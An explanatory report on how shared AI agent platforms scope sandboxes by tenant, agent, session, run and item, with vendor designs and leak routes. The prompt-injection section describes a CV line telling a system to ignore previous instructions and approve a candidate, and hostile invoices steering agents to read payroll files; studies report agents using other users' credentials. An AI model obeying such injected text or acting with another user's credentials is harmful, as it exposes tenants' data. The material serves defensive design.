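# Sandbox scoping in shared AI agent platforms: isolating tenants, agents, runs and items from one another

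## How shared platforms run agents, and what can leak

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a mail account, that works through a task over many steps. Many companies run their agents on a shared platform, which provides many customers with the model, the computers and the software that connects the two. Because agents write and execute code, the platform confines that code in sandboxes, which are restricted environments with their own files and processes. A sandbox can be assigned to an agent, a user, a conversation, a single run or a single piece of input, and that unit is the sandbox's scope. Work that shares a sandbox can also share files, settings and passwords, so the scope largely determines which pieces of work can reach each other.

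### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and writes the loop out as an algorithm. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to total the unpaid invoices in a folder. A control program, which engineers usually call a harness, receives the message and sends it to the model along with the earlier conversation, any relevant stored memory and descriptions of the available tools. If the text the model returns contains a request to use a tool, such as a short script that reads every file in the folder, the control program extracts the command and passes it to the sandbox, which executes it. The control program then adds the output, whether a total or an error message, to the list of messages and sends the whole list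 to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the control program reaches its limit on steps.

The model works only from the text in the list and has no direct access to the folder. Whatever a command prints becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next command. In all four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, successive tools wrote to one common list, so a faulty or malicious result from one tool could influence how the agent used the next.

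The control program can run inside or outside the sandbox. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic first put the conversation record, control program and sandbox of its hosted agent service in a single container. This made file edits simple, but if the container failed, the session was lost, and model-generated code ran in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic has since moved the control program out, and the program now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving a string of text. OpenAI's guide to sandbox agents recommends the same separation, with approvals, billing and audit logs kept outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace instead runs the whole agent inside a virtual machine that serves one user.

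### Who shares which part

Scope determines who shares the sandbox, but not who shares the model service, the control program, the storage or the outside services that an agent uses.

A platform may use one model service to answer requests from all its customers. Serving software often saves computation by reusing intermediate results when two requests begin with the same text. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools), reports that Wu and colleagues exploited this reuse to recover large portions of other users' queries. No choice of sandbox would have prevented this, because the leak is in the model service.

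The control program may also serve many conversations. In Anthropic's design, it keeps no state between them and reloads each conversation's log from storage, so the main risk is that it requests the wrong log. Storage can outlast any sandbox and be shared by several. In an example from Agenta's *Sandbox isolation and security*, the documentation of a platform for running agents, two agents have separate cloud sandboxes, but both sandboxes mount the same files if each agent's configuration lists the same drive. External services such as mailboxes, code hosts and databases are outside the sandbox, so two runs in separate sandboxes can still delete each other's drafts if they log in to the same mailbox.

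### Tenants, agents, sessions, runs and items

A platform might give a sandbox to any of five units of work. The example of an accountancy firm that rents an invoice-handling agent illustrates all five.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | A customer or organisation whose data must stay separate from that of others on the platform | The accountancy firm |
| Agent | A configured model with instructions and tools, which may serve many users and run many times | The firm's invoice assistant |
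| Session | A series of runs that continue one conversation; some products call it a thread | A bookkeeper's afternoon exchange with the assistant about one supplier |
| Run | One execution, from trigger to finish | The work between one message from the bookkeeper and the reply |
| Item | One unit of input within a run | One invoice in a batch of 200 |

People often use "run" and "session" loosely, but the difference affects what data stays in the sandbox. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes how Amazon's AgentCore Runtime service gives each session a small virtual machine, which starts with the session's first request. Later requests with the same session ID reach the same machine, with the files and settings that earlier requests left there. By default, the machine stops after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total. Keeping the files suits a conversation, where a bookkeeper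 who writes "now do the same for March" expects the February script to still be there. But a job that starts every night at two o'clock doesn't continue a conversation, and its operator may well want an empty sandbox each time.

Product documentation does not always distinguish runs from sessions. Agenta says that each run in its cloud mode gets its own sandbox, but also that sandboxes are reusable across the turns of one session, so by the definitions above they are scoped to a session. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* defines a session as a running agent instance that performs a specific task, but the user can send it further messages as it works, so one session can contain several runs. Microsoft comes closer to run scope in Azure Logic Apps Automation, where each run of a managed agent gets an isolated working directory, although two runs might still share other resources.

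An item is a smaller unit than a run. In n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, a step that receives a list of items processes each one individually. This doesn't by itself isolate the items from one another, so 200 invoices can pass one by one through the same folder.

### What can leak

Three things can pass between pieces of work in a shared sandbox: files, environment and credentials.

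Files are the documents, scripts and other data on the sandbox's disk. Suppose one run saves a client's payroll in the working folder as "report.csv". A later run for a different client looks for a file with that name, finds the payroll and attaches it to an email.

The environment is the set of values and settings that a command inherits, such as the address of the database it should use. For example, a run that tests a new report might edit the sandbox's start-up script so that database tools connect to a test copy. If the next run starts in the same sandbox with that edit still in place, it will prepare the month's real accounts from the test copy's invented figures.

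Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a service uses to identify who is making a request. For example, if a finance director's run signs in to the bank and leaves the login token in the home folder, a trainee's later run in the same sandbox can use the signed-in banking tool to make payments that the trainee has no right to make.

When a customer hosts Agenta and runs agents locally, every run executes in one container. Agenta warns that an agent there can read the working directory of another agent running at the same time, the container's environment variables, and any credential the operator has mounted. It tells customers to switch to cloud sandboxes for any deployment with several users.

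Such events are generally called cross-run contamination, which means that data, settings or instructions from one run reach or alter another run that should not depend on them. Reading another run's payroll file breaches confidentiality but leaves the payroll correct, while changing the database setting spoils the other run's result even if the run that changed it learns nothing. A defence can stop one kind of damage and permit the other. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product for running coding agents with a mode that mounts the user's code repository read-only. The agent cannot modify the original, but it can read everything in it, including password files that the user never meant to publish.

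Both can happen by accident. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a shared memory from 763 past logins by the 99 simulated users of the AppWorld test environment. The paper measured separately whether another user's credential reached the model, whether the agent used it, and whether the other user's account changed. The memory supplied another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps that a task required, but agents seldom acted on it. One model did so in none of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in 3 of 60 with another. In a stress test, the memory lacked the user's own login for an app and presented a single login from another user as theirs. Each of seven models then used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed something in it in 4 to 15. The stress test was designed to be unfavourable, so its figures do not estimate how often this happens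 in practice, but they do show that a count of exposed credentials is a poor measure of harm.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied accidental changes to behaviour. In their example, one user tells a hospital-database agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this, and a later user who means the calendar year gets a wrong patient count without any warning. Across three datasets, harmless conventions like this changed 57% to 71% of later users' results. Here too the conditions favoured contamination, because Yang and colleagues paired each convention with tasks it was relevant to and ran the agents on GPT-4o, now an old model. Both experiments concern shared memory, but a file or setting left in a sandbox poses the same problem if nothing records whose it was and when it applied.

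An attacker can use the same routes on purpose. The attack in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) plants hostile content in something the agent keeps, and a later, possibly innocent, request activates it. Agents that resisted attacks within a single interaction remained vulnerable to this delayed kind, which testing one run at a time would miss.

### Prompt injection, and why commands are untrusted

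Outsiders usually plant such content through prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate.

The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent defence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that they "inherently" do "not distinguish" between instructions and data. It calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing its authority. Infosecurity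 Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the centre's warning that the problem may never be fully mitigated.

Developers have made these attacks harder but have not stopped them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of attempts succeeded overall, and every model failed at least sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a low rate is a risk, because an attacker may be able to send a thousand emails. The rates may well be lower for the newer models that have since replaced these, but in November 2026 the AI developer Reflection was co-sponsoring a large public bounty for such attacks with other leading labs, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

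This is why a platform has to treat an agent's commands as untrusted even when it trusts the user. The bookkeeper is honest, but the supplier who wrote the invoice may not be, and the model receives both people's words in the same list. The command that reaches the sandbox does not show whose words prompted it. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to a computer user who has fallen for a phishing email, from whom the operating system must still protect everyone else. A model can also delete the wrong folder by mistake. These risks extend to routine tasks, since NVIDIA points out that agents generate and execute code even for jobs like summarising email or updating a wiki.

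### The strength of a wall and the work inside it

Sandboxes differ in how they separate the code inside from the machine outside. The crucial component is the kernel, the core of an operating system. It controls files, memory and network connections, and programs get access to these through system calls.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. On Linux, features called namespaces give it its own list of files, processes and network connections, and control groups limit its memory and processor time. Containers on one machine all use the same kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let code in one container reach the others. System-call filters reduce this risk. The simplest ones refuse dangerous requests to the kernel outright, a technique that *AgentBay* (2025), a paper on agent sandboxes, mentions for running students' untrusted programs. Google's gVisor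 goes further by placing a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the real kernel. The substitute handles most calls itself. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly. Code inside it must get past both that kernel and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, before it reaches the host.

Engineers generally rank these walls in that order, from weaker to stronger, though how well each one holds depends on its configuration and on flaws that researchers keep finding. But a wall doesn't protect the things inside it from each other. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* states that any code inside a session's microVM can obtain the credentials of the agent's role, regardless of file permissions there. AWS also leaves it to the customer's software to track which session belongs to which user.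 If that software gives two users the same session ID, both users' sessions run in one microVM, and its separate kernel does not isolate them. Customers sometimes want this kind of sharing. On another version of the service, AWS lets two agents with the same session ID collaborate on one machine with one set of files.

Strength and scope are therefore separate choices. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to limit scope that has little to do with attackers. A sandbox that contains only the current task removes irrelevant material from the model's surroundings, which makes the task simpler. For security, strength and scope trade off against each other, as the accountancy firm illustrates. Suppose a supplier's invoice carries an injected command to collect payroll files. If all the firm's agents share one microVM, an agent that follows the command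 doesn't need to escape the sandbox, because the payroll files are already inside. If each run has its own container, the agent can reach only that run's invoices unless it gets past the kernel's isolation. If it does, it may reach the files of other firms on the same machine.

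## Sandbox scope and sandbox identity

Each time an agent needs to run a command, the platform uses a key to pick a sandbox. The key is a piece of text computed from facts about the work, such as which customer it belongs to and which conversation it continues. If a live sandbox already exists under that key, the platform reuses it. If not, the platform creates one and records it under the key. The key is the sandbox's identity, and the facts used to compute it set the sandbox's scope.

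### How a key sets the scope

A key can draw on six fields: the tenant, the user, the agent, the session, the run and the item. A scope selects which of these fields the key uses, and two pieces of work share a sandbox when they have the same values for all the selected fields.

Adding a field to a key can split work that used to share a sandbox, but it can never merge work that was in separate sandboxes. With no fields, every piece of work has the same empty key, so the whole platform shares one sandbox.

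The values also have to be unambiguous. Every night's batch has a sixteenth invoice, so a key made only of the item number would put all the sixteenth invoices in one sandbox. The key has to include the run as well, unless item numbers never repeat.

Few products print their formula. TanStack's *Lifecycle & Snapshots*, part of the documentation for a set of open-source web development libraries, is an exception:

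`hash(threadId + sandbox.id + provider + workspaceHash + tenant?)`

The hash turns the combined text into a short code. The thread is the session, `sandbox.id` is a name the developer chose, and the provider is the service that supplies the sandbox. The workspace hash changes when the developer changes the code repository or the setup steps. The question mark means the tenant is optional. The formula does not include the run, so successive runs in a conversation reuse the sandbox unless the developer sets `reuse` to "none" to get a fresh one for every run.

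Work with the same key may share a sandbox, but earlier files may be gone if that sandbox has stopped. TanStack's library first tries to resume the running sandbox for a key. If it can't, it tries to restore the latest snapshot (a saved state of a sandbox), and if that also fails, it builds a new sandbox. On Amazon's AgentCore Runtime, a session ID stays valid after the session's microVM stops, but the next request with that ID starts a new microVM. The new microVM's disk is empty unless the customer has configured persistent storage.

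### From one shared sandbox to one per item

The usual scopes, from coarse to fine, look like this for the accountancy firm.

| Scope | Fields in the key | What it newly separates | What still shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared sandbox | None | Nothing | All work on the platform |
| Per agent | Tenant, agent | The invoice assistant from the payroll assistant | Everyone at the firm who uses the invoice assistant |
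| Per user and agent | Tenant, user, agent | The bookkeeper's work from the finance director's | All the bookkeeper's conversations with that assistant |
| Per session | Session | A conversation about one supplier from a conversation about another | Every request in one conversation |
| Per run | Run | One request from the follow-up to it | Every invoice in a batch |
| Per item | Run, item | One invoice from the next | Only the commands that handle that invoice |

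The per-agent key should include the tenant, even though the agent's ID already implies the firm when each firm builds its own assistant. If the platform's operator instead offers one ready-made invoice assistant to every firm, a key with only the agent's ID would put all those firms in one sandbox. The last three rows can leave the tenant out only if no two firms ever have the same session or run ID.

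Product settings don't always use these words the same way. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install themselves, the "agent" scope puts all of an agent's sandboxed sessions in one shared container. In Station, a platform from CloudShip AI, the "agent" setting creates a new container for every agent run.

Station also has a mode that starts a fresh container each time the agent calls the code tool. This scope is narrower than a run, but it differs from per-item scope. One call might run a script that processes all 1,000 invoices in a batch, while a single difficult invoice might take ten calls, each starting without the previous call's files.

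### Users and agents cut across each other

The scopes in the table can't all be ranked from broadest to narrowest. Suppose the bookkeeper and the finance director each use both the invoice assistant and the payroll assistant. A per-agent key creates one sandbox for each assistant, and each sandbox holds both people's files. A per-user key creates one sandbox for each person, and each sandbox holds files from both assistants.

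Neither a per-agent key nor a per-user key is narrower than the other. If a hostile invoice takes over the bookkeeper's invoice assistant, a per-agent key exposes whatever the finance director gave that assistant but nothing from payroll, while a per-user key exposes the bookkeeper's payroll work but nothing of the director's. The per-agent key is probably better where staff all have the same access rights but the assistants handle very different material, and the per-user key is probably better where one assistant serves people with different rights. A key with both the agent and the user creates four sandboxes and avoids the choice.

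LangChain, which makes software for building agents, likewise distinguishes between the conversation, the user and the configured agent, and lets developers share or divide memory and files by any of them.

A session can also span several users or several agents. Anthropic's Claude Tag lets people call its model from a workplace chat channel. According to Anthropic, each thread is a session with its own sandbox, and the session acts with the channel's credentials no matter who made the request. Colleagues who reply in the same thread are therefore presumably working in the same sandbox. Station's "workflow" setting gives one container to all the agents in a workflow, so that one agent can write code and the next can test the same files.

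Each run belongs to one session and each item to one run, so per-item scope always separates at least as much as per-run scope, and per-run scope at least as much as per-session scope.

### One hostile invoice among a thousand

Suppose the firm's invoice assistant processes 1,000 invoices every night in one run, 25 for each of the firm's 40 client companies. One hostile invoice contains an injected instruction, and the agent follows it and runs a command that reads every file it can find. Exposure is the other work that such a run can read or change, and counting it in invoices makes the size of these differences easier to see.

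| Scope | Fields in the key | Other invoices exposed | How many belong to other clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per agent, 30 nights of files kept | Tenant, agent | 29,999 | 29,250 |
| Per run | Run | 999 | 975 |
| Per client, 30 nights of files kept | Tenant, agent, client | 749 | 0 |
| Per client within a run | Run, client | 24 | 0 |
| Per item | Run, item | 0 | 0 |

The figures are based on three assumptions: a command can read everything in its sandbox, the sandbox holds all the invoices in its scope, and the command reaches nothing outside the sandbox. The first assumption is realistic. On AgentCore's persistent file systems, for example, AWS stores file permissions but does not enforce them within a session, because the agent is the only user of the machine. The second makes the figures too high for a firm that deletes each invoice after processing it. If the agent can also log in to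 a mailbox or an accounting system, the third makes them too low.

Per-agent exposure grows with time. After *n* nights it is 1,000*n* − 1. That is 999 on the first night, the same as under per-run scope, and 29,999 on the thirtieth. A test on a newly installed system would therefore show no difference between the two scopes.

In the third row, too, neither scope is narrower in every respect. A sandbox that belongs to one client for a month exposes fewer invoices than one that belongs to a single night's run, and none of them are another company's. But it also exposes invoices from up to 29 nights earlier. An accountancy firm owes confidentiality to each client separately, so the boundary between clients probably matters more to it than the boundary between nights.

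The platform also can't draw that boundary by itself. It treats the firm as the tenant, and the 40 clients appear only as names inside the invoices. The firm has to sort the invoices by client and supply the client as a field. Sorting them by their contents would be risky, because a hostile invoice could name the wrong client.

Two scopes from the earlier table are missing here because their results depend on how the firm sets up the job. If a scheduler starts the run under the same service account every night, adding the user to a per-agent key leaves the exposure at 29,999. With per-session scope, the exposure is 999 if each night's run starts a new session, and 29,999 if one session continues all month and its files persist. On AgentCore the files would not persist by default, because the idle microVM would stop long before the next run.

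### OpenClaw

OpenClaw has separate settings for whether to use sandboxes, how many to create and which technology to use. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, sandboxing was off by default as of July 2026. If an operator turned it on, each agent got its own container unless the operator chose one per session or one shared by all sandboxed sessions. The page calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary". With one container per agent, the invoice job would reach the 29,999 figure if the container and its files lasted the month.

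In the shared scope, OpenClaw ignores agent-specific container settings because all agents share one container, which can have only one configuration. An operator who gave the payroll agent stricter settings would lose them by choosing this scope.

Session scope gives each session its own sandbox, so it cannot separate two people whose conversations count as one session and share a session key. *From Laptop to Organization*, from the United Nations University, reports that OpenClaw's default session mode merges all conversations into a single context, so that in a shared deployment one user's history, files and keys become visible to another. However, OpenClaw does give group and channel conversations their own session keys, so the problem applies to conversations that end up in the agent's main session. One of the sandbox modes also sandboxes every session except the main one.

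Separate containers can still share files. By default each sandbox has its own working folder, but an operator can mount the agent's folder into the sandbox with write access. Two session-scoped containers of one agent would then share that folder even though their keys differ.

OpenClaw has since added a rule for deployments with several users. An operator can require a sandbox for everyone with a certain role, such as guest. These sandboxes are separated by the profile of the person who created the session, whatever scope the operator has set. Two guests who use the same agent therefore get separate environments even when the scope is "agent" or "shared", and two sessions created by the same guest share one environment even when the scope is "session". This makes sense if the main concern is one guest reading another's files, but it doesn't protect a guest who opens a hostile document in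 one conversation and keeps confidential ones in another.

If OpenClaw cannot link the creator to a profile, as with a message from a chat channel, it requires each session to run in its own sandbox. If sandboxing is unavailable, the session fails instead of running commands on the host machine.

### LangChain and Mastra

LangChain's open-source library, Deep Agents, leaves the scope to a few lines of code that the developer writes. LangChain's *Sandboxes* describes two common patterns: thread scope, which is the default and gives each conversation its own sandbox, and assistant scope, in which all conversations with one configured agent share a sandbox. The example code for thread scope works as follows:

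1. Read the thread's ID from the settings that came with the run.
2. Put "thread-" in front of the ID to make a sandbox name.
3. Ask the sandbox service for a list of sandboxes and keep any whose name matches exactly.
4. If there is a match, use the first one.
5. If there is none, create a sandbox with that name and a one-hour idle limit.

The version for assistant scope puts "assistant-" in front of the assistant's ID and sets no idle limit. Both versions identify a sandbox by its name alone. The code implies that two assistants running on the same thread would share a sandbox under thread scope, because the name doesn't include the assistant's ID. The name doesn't include the user's ID either, so under assistant scope all users of an assistant share one sandbox.

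LangChain's *create_sandbox*, the reference page for the command, says that the idle limit stops the sandbox and that a separate timer controls deletion, although the example describes the limit as cleaning up the sandbox. If the developer sets no idle limit, the server stops the sandbox after ten minutes. Another setting determines whether the files survive a stop.

LangChain also sells a managed version that creates, names and reuses the sandboxes itself, always by thread. It never replaces a thread's sandbox, so if someone deletes it, later operations fail and the user has to start a new thread. If a later run on the thread requests more memory, the platform reuses the existing sandbox and logs a warning, but if the run requests different mounted storage, it gets a different sandbox. In effect, the key includes the mounted storage but not the amount of memory. This is sensible for isolation,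 because changing the storage changes which data the agent can reach.

In Mastra, another toolkit for building agents, a developer who simply attaches a sandbox to an agent gets what Mastra's *Sandboxes and filesystems* calls a static sandbox, which all requests and conversations with that agent share. If the developer configures the sandbox for the whole application, all the agents that inherit the configuration share it too. Mastra's simplest option runs commands on the application's own computer and doesn't isolate them by default.

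To narrow the scope, the developer writes a resolver, a function that receives the details of a request and returns a sandbox. A second function, `sandboxCacheKey`, returns the key under which Mastra caches that sandbox. If the key is the user's ID, each user has one sandbox, and if it is the thread's ID, each conversation has one. According to Mastra's *Sandbox*, without a key Mastra keeps the resolver's sandbox only for the current request, which is close to per-run scope. For the invoice job, a key made from the date and the client would give the figure of 24 if the firm made a separate request for each client.

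This is more flexible than a fixed list of scopes, but a developer who never reads about resolvers gets the widest sharing. LangChain's default pattern tends toward narrower sharing, because a developer who copies the first example gets a separate sandbox for each conversation.

### AgentCore

AWS AgentCore runs one microVM per session ID, but the customer's application creates the IDs and so determines the sandbox's scope. AWS requires IDs of at least 33 characters and advises customers to use different ones for different users or conversations. An application that uses one ID per person has per-user scope, while one that creates a new ID for every request has something close to per-run scope. The accountancy firm could create one ID per client each night and have 40 microVMs.

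Since August 2026 AWS has also offered a version called Instances, which runs agents on ordinary virtual machines in the customer's own account. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, its key consists of the session ID and the capacity provider, the configuration that supplies the machines. Because the key doesn't include the agent, agents can share a machine. AWS warns that neither containers nor processes form a security boundary between them, so customers should put agents on the same machine only if the agents can trust each other.

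InfoQ (2026) reports that these sessions can last up to 14 days, compared with eight hours for a microVM. If the firm kept one such session for its nightly job and never deleted anything, a hostile invoice on the fourteenth night would expose 13,999 others. InfoQ also describes a similar design at Microsoft, where each Foundry hosted agent session gets its own virtual machine and a home directory that the service restores when the session resumes.

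All of this comes from the vendors' descriptions of their designs. It shows which work the platforms are meant to separate, but not whether the separation holds under attack.

### Missing and empty fields

Work that should be separate must get different keys, and work that should continue in the same place must get the same key. If the key lacks a field, work that differs only in that field gets the same key, even when it should be separate.

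OpenClaw's developers fixed a fault of this sort. An operator can run several workspaces on one machine, and two of them might both have an agent called "main". Because the key included only the agent or session, both agents got the same key and shared containers, browsers and remote connections. OpenClaw now adds the agent's workspace path to the key, except in the shared scope, which is meant to ignore it.

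The repair changed the formula, and with it every key. Existing sandboxes no longer matched any key, so each agent started again with an empty sandbox. A related change, which added the creator's profile, left behind old workspaces whose owner was ambiguous. OpenClaw neither deletes nor adopts these. Its guidance is for operators to recover the files they need one by one, and not to copy a whole ambiguous environment into a trusted user's workspace.

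TanStack's formula shows a milder case. An August 2026 version of the same page stated that changing the sandbox's image, the template of software it starts from, would produce a different key. The current version states that it does not and tells developers to change `sandbox.id` as well, though the printed formula is the same in both. A developer who followed the earlier text and switched to an image with a security fix might have kept resuming sandboxes built from the old one. The optional tenant field creates a more serious problem. If an application with several customers omits it and lets each customer number its own threads, two customers' threads numbered 12 will have the same key whenever the other fields match.

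A field in the formula can also be empty in practice. Mastra's example for per-thread storage names each folder `threads/` followed by the thread ID from the request, without checking that the ID exists. In JavaScript, inserting a missing value into text usually produces the word "undefined", so two requests without an ID would both use the folder `threads/undefined`. This is inferred from the published code, not from a reported incident, and it would not affect an application that always sets the ID. LangChain's Python example raises an error if the ID is missing, so the run stops. On AgentCore, requests without a consistent session ID may each go to a new microVM, which is slower but exposes nothing.

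Judging again from the code, Mastra's two functions could also cause users to share a sandbox meant for one person. The resolver picks the sandbox, but the cache key determines who gets it next. If the resolver creates a sandbox for the current user but the cache key contains only the tenant, Mastra would store the first user's sandbox under the tenant's key and give it to everyone else in that tenant. Someone reviewing only the resolver would miss the error, because the resolver itself would look correct.

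### Identifiers that the caller can choose

Even a complete key fails if users can put someone else's values into it. AWS describes how this can happen on the Instances version of AgentCore. A customer's web application often calls AWS with a single identity for all its users. AWS checks that this identity may use the agent and that the session ID has the right format, but not that the session belongs to the person making the request. If the application accepts the session ID from the user's browser, the trainee can send the finance director's session ID, and AWS will route the request to the director's sandbox. The trainee can then ask the agent which files are there.

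IDs that are hard to guess make this more difficult. The sample ID in AWS's guide, `user-123456-conversation-12345678`, has the required 33 characters but would be easy for a colleague to imitate. AWS also suggests a random ID. Random IDs can still leak through logs and shared links, so AWS tells customers to derive the ID on the server from the user's verified login and never to accept it from the browser. For high-security deployments, it recommends a separate AWS identity for each user or group, so that AWS itself can refuse the request. AWS's audit log records the caller's identity with the session ID, so customers can look for sessions that one identity created and another entered, but not if all users share a single identity.

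LangChain's example could have the same weakness because it uses whatever thread ID comes with the run. LangChain's server software lets developers mark each thread with its owner and refuse requests from anyone else, and the sandbox lookup depends on that earlier check. OpenClaw builds some of the protection into the key. When a role requires a sandbox, a session whose raw ID happens to match a profile's cannot use that profile's environment.

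### Two first requests at once

A correct key can still fail at its second purpose, which is to bring continuing work back to the same sandbox. This can happen when a platform looks for a sandbox and creates one in two separate steps. TanStack's *Sandbox Instance Durability* describes two runs for a new thread that start at nearly the same moment on different servers. Each run looks up the key, finds no record, and creates its own sandbox.

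No customer sees another's data, but the conversation now has two sandboxes. TanStack requires the record store to replace the whole record for a key on each write, so the later record presumably overwrites the earlier one. The next run would then resume one sandbox and find only half the files. The other sandbox would still hold its copy of the client's documents, but no record would point to it, so a cleanup job that works from the records would miss it.

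LangChain's example has the same two steps, and assistant scope makes a collision more likely because two users' conversations can start at the same moment and look up the same name. The result is probably different, though. LangChain's *Update a sandbox* requires names to be unique within a tenant, at least when someone renames a sandbox, and LangChain's client library has an error for creating something that already exists. The slower request would then most likely fail, and because the example doesn't handle that error, that user's first message would fail too. A developer could fix this by catching the error and repeating the lookup.

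The general remedy is a lock, which lets only one worker at a time look up or create the sandbox for a given key. In TanStack's *Locks*, the second run waits and then uses the sandbox that the first one made. A lock in one program's memory works only within that program, so a platform with several servers needs a lock shared by all of them. That lock must expire, or a server that crashed while holding it would block the conversation permanently. But if the lock expires while a server is only paused, that server can resume after another has taken the lock. TanStack's design sends the resumed server a signal to stop, but the code that creates the sandbox has to act on it.

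Trigger.dev, a service for running background jobs, suggests a simpler arrangement for per-run sandboxes. The program stores a placeholder under the run's ID as soon as it starts creating the sandbox. Any later step in the same program finds the placeholder and waits for the sandbox instead of creating a second one. Like a lock in memory, this works only if the whole run stays within one program.

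## What one run leaves for the next: files, packages and memory

A run may save a report, install a library, change a setting and record a supplier's habits in the agent's memory. Leftover state is anything that remains after a run and can affect a later one. Some of it is inside the sandbox and disappears when the platform deletes the sandbox. The rest is stored outside the sandbox, and the platform restores it when the next run starts.

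### Seven kinds of leftover state

Suppose the accountancy firm gives each run of its invoice assistant a fresh sandbox, built from a clean image, and deletes it afterwards.

| Leftover | Example | Does a fresh sandbox per run remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working files | A client's payroll saved as "report.csv" | Yes, unless the folder is on storage outside the sandbox |
| Installed packages | A library for reading PDFs | Yes, unless the platform saves them in the image or reinstalls them from a list |
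| Caches | Last week's exchange rates | Yes for a cache inside the sandbox, no for one on a shared server |
| Configuration and start-up files | A script that sets the database address | Yes in the sandbox's home folder, no in a code repository that the next run also opens |
| Background processes | A program that watches a folder for new invoices | Yes, but not a scheduled task that the platform keeps |
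| Skills | Written instructions for handling credit notes | Usually no |
| Memory | A note that a supplier has changed its bank details | No, if the store is outside the sandbox |

Start-up files are easy to miss because they can run without anyone opening them. Docker lists several that run during ordinary development work, including build files, editor tasks and Git hooks. Hooks are scripts that the version-control program Git runs at set moments, such as when someone saves a change, and they don't appear in Git's usual list of changes. If an agent's run leaves a hook in a repository that the sandbox shares with the user's computer, the hook can execute later in another sandbox or on the computer itself.

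A background process can also connect two runs that never overlap. In a reused sandbox, a program that the trainee's run started in the morning can read the files that the finance director's run creates in the afternoon. Gumloop, a platform for building agents, lets background commands run for up to six hours. Deleting the sandbox stops the program, but restoring a snapshot that includes memory as well as disk can bring it back.

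Skills and memory differ from the rest because they are meant to outlast a run. A skill is a set of reusable instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. A memory store holds facts and past solutions, and the control program adds the relevant ones to the model's input. A platform that discarded both after every run would lose the features customers wanted.

### How AWS Lambda reuses environments

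Cloud providers faced this problem before they ran agents. AWS Lambda runs short programs, called functions, whenever a request arrives. Preparing an execution environment takes time, so Lambda may keep one after a request and reuse it for the next. Files in the environment's temporary folder and values in the program's memory can remain from the earlier request. This is useful if the program has loaded a large table, but harmful if it has left the last caller's data in a variable.

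According to AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies*, Lambda never reuses an environment across different customers or different versions of a function. But AWS's customer is often a software company with its own customers. If a company sells invoicing software to accountancy firms and serves them all through one function, two firms' requests can run one after the other in the same environment. The company could create a separate function for each firm, but it might have thousands to manage. It could instead write its own clean-up code, which leaves the whole burden on its developers, according to AWS's *re:Invent 2025*.

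In November 2025, AWS (2025) added a tenant isolation mode to Lambda. The company using Lambda sends a tenant identifier with each request, and Lambda uses it to choose an environment that has served only that tenant. AWS's *Tenant isolation* states that environments are never reused across tenants in this mode, but may otherwise be reused for any request to the same function.

AWS demonstrated the mode with a function that counts its own requests. When an engineer called it twice for tenant A, it returned 1 and then 2, so the second request had found the count left by the first. The first call for tenant B returned 1, so B's request had not reached A's environment. For the accountancy firm, the mode would keep other firms' data out of its environment, but one client's files could still be in the temporary folder when the next client's invoices arrive.

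All tenants also share the function's code and access role in this mode. According to the European edition of AWS's *Tenant isolation*, AWS charges each time Lambda creates an isolated environment and allows at most 2,500 of them, active or idle, for every 1,000 requests the function can handle at once.

### When one user's habits change another's answers

An ordinary program uses a leftover file only if its code looks for one. An agent is less predictable because its model may act on any text it receives, including a note that was correct only for someone else.

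Yang and colleagues tested 34 conventions, including the "last year" one. They tried each on up to three later tasks that the agent completed correctly without it, and ran each pairing of convention and task three times, with and without the earlier conversation in the shared state. Two sets of tasks used hospital databases, and the third used a simulated Slack workspace. In one Slack case, a user accepts the agent's explanation that the general channel is only for official announcements. Another user then asks the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. The general channel has the most members, but the agent posts the survey in a smaller one.

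Yang and colleagues then tried having a model remove personal conventions from each record before the agent stored it. If the model could not separate them from the rest of the record, it stored nothing. The share of affected runs fell from 57% to 6% in Slack, from 71% to 33% on one hospital database, and only from 60% to 41% on the other.

The difference arose because the Slack agent kept conversations, while the hospital agent kept past questions with the code that had answered them. Cleaning removed the sentence asking for whole numbers but left the rounding command in the code, which the agent then copied. A better filter might find that command, but a way of counting patients can shape the whole program, including the order in which it combines tables, so there is no single line to delete. For such conventions, cleaning reduced the rate only from 44% to 41% on one database and from 64%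 to 50% on the other.

Most of the damage was hard to notice. Without cleaning, 98% of failures on the simpler database were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. On the more complex database, 41% of failures produced no answer, which a user would at least see.

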